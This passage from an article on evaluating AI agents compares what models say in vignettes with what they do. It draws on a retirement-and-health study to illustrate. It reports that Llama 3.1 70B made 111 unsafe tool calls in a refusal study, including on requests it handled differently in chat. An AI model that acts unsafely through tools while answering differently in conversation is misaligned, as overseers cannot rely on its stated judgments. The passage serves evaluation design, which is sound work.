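In their application, older Americans estimated their chance of working in two years' time if their health were good and if it were poor, and a later survey recorded their health and whether they worked. Comparing healthy and unhealthy people could mislead, because people who want to retire early may also take less care of their health. Suppose poor health raises the share out of work from 10% to 20% among people who are keen to work, and from 50% to 60% among people who are less keen. If 80% of unhealthy people but only 30% of healthy people are less keen, then 52% of unhealthy people and 22%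 of healthy people are out of work. The simple comparison gives an effect of 30 percentage points, while comparing people who are equally keen gives the correct 10.

In the real data, people's estimates implied that poor health raised the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect on actual choices was smaller, and sorting people by their answers barely changed it. Méango and colleagues conclude that errors in people's answers mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

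Their method requires that the same hidden traits drive both answers and actions, and that the answers reveal those traits. This assumption is plausible when the trait is a person's wish to retire, but it is less certain for AI models, given the evidence that a model's judgments and choices depend mostly on different internal activity. Evaluators also have less need for the method, because they can randomly assign the feature they want to study. It would be more useful for analyzing records of real use, because companies may give the riskiest tasks to the models they trust most.

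### Uses that don't need the right level

Vignettes take little work to run, so they can help a developer decide which requests to test with tools. In the refusal study described earlier, Llama 3.1 70B made 111 unsafe tool calls. Testing only the requests it hadn't refused in chat, about a quarter of the total, would have found 44 of these calls, compared with about 27 for a random selection of the same size. But it would have missed the other 67, so the developer should also test a random sample of the requests the model refused in chat.

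Vignettes can also compare many circumstances at once. A company could describe hundreds of combinations of payee, fee, deadline and country, then build tasks for the few that change the answers most. DelegationBench supports this use, since every model's judgments helped predict in which scenarios it would act. The tasks should also include some features that made no difference in the vignettes, because an agent may react to a detail that seems unimportant in a description.

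Some questions are only about what a model knows. If a bank forbids transfers to new payees without a phone call, a vignette can show whether the model applies that rule correctly to an unusual case. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt a test from their criticism if no one uses it to draw conclusions about behavior. A wrong answer shows the bank that it needs to explain the rule better before giving the model access to any accounts. After a right answer, the bank still has to test whether the agent makes the call.
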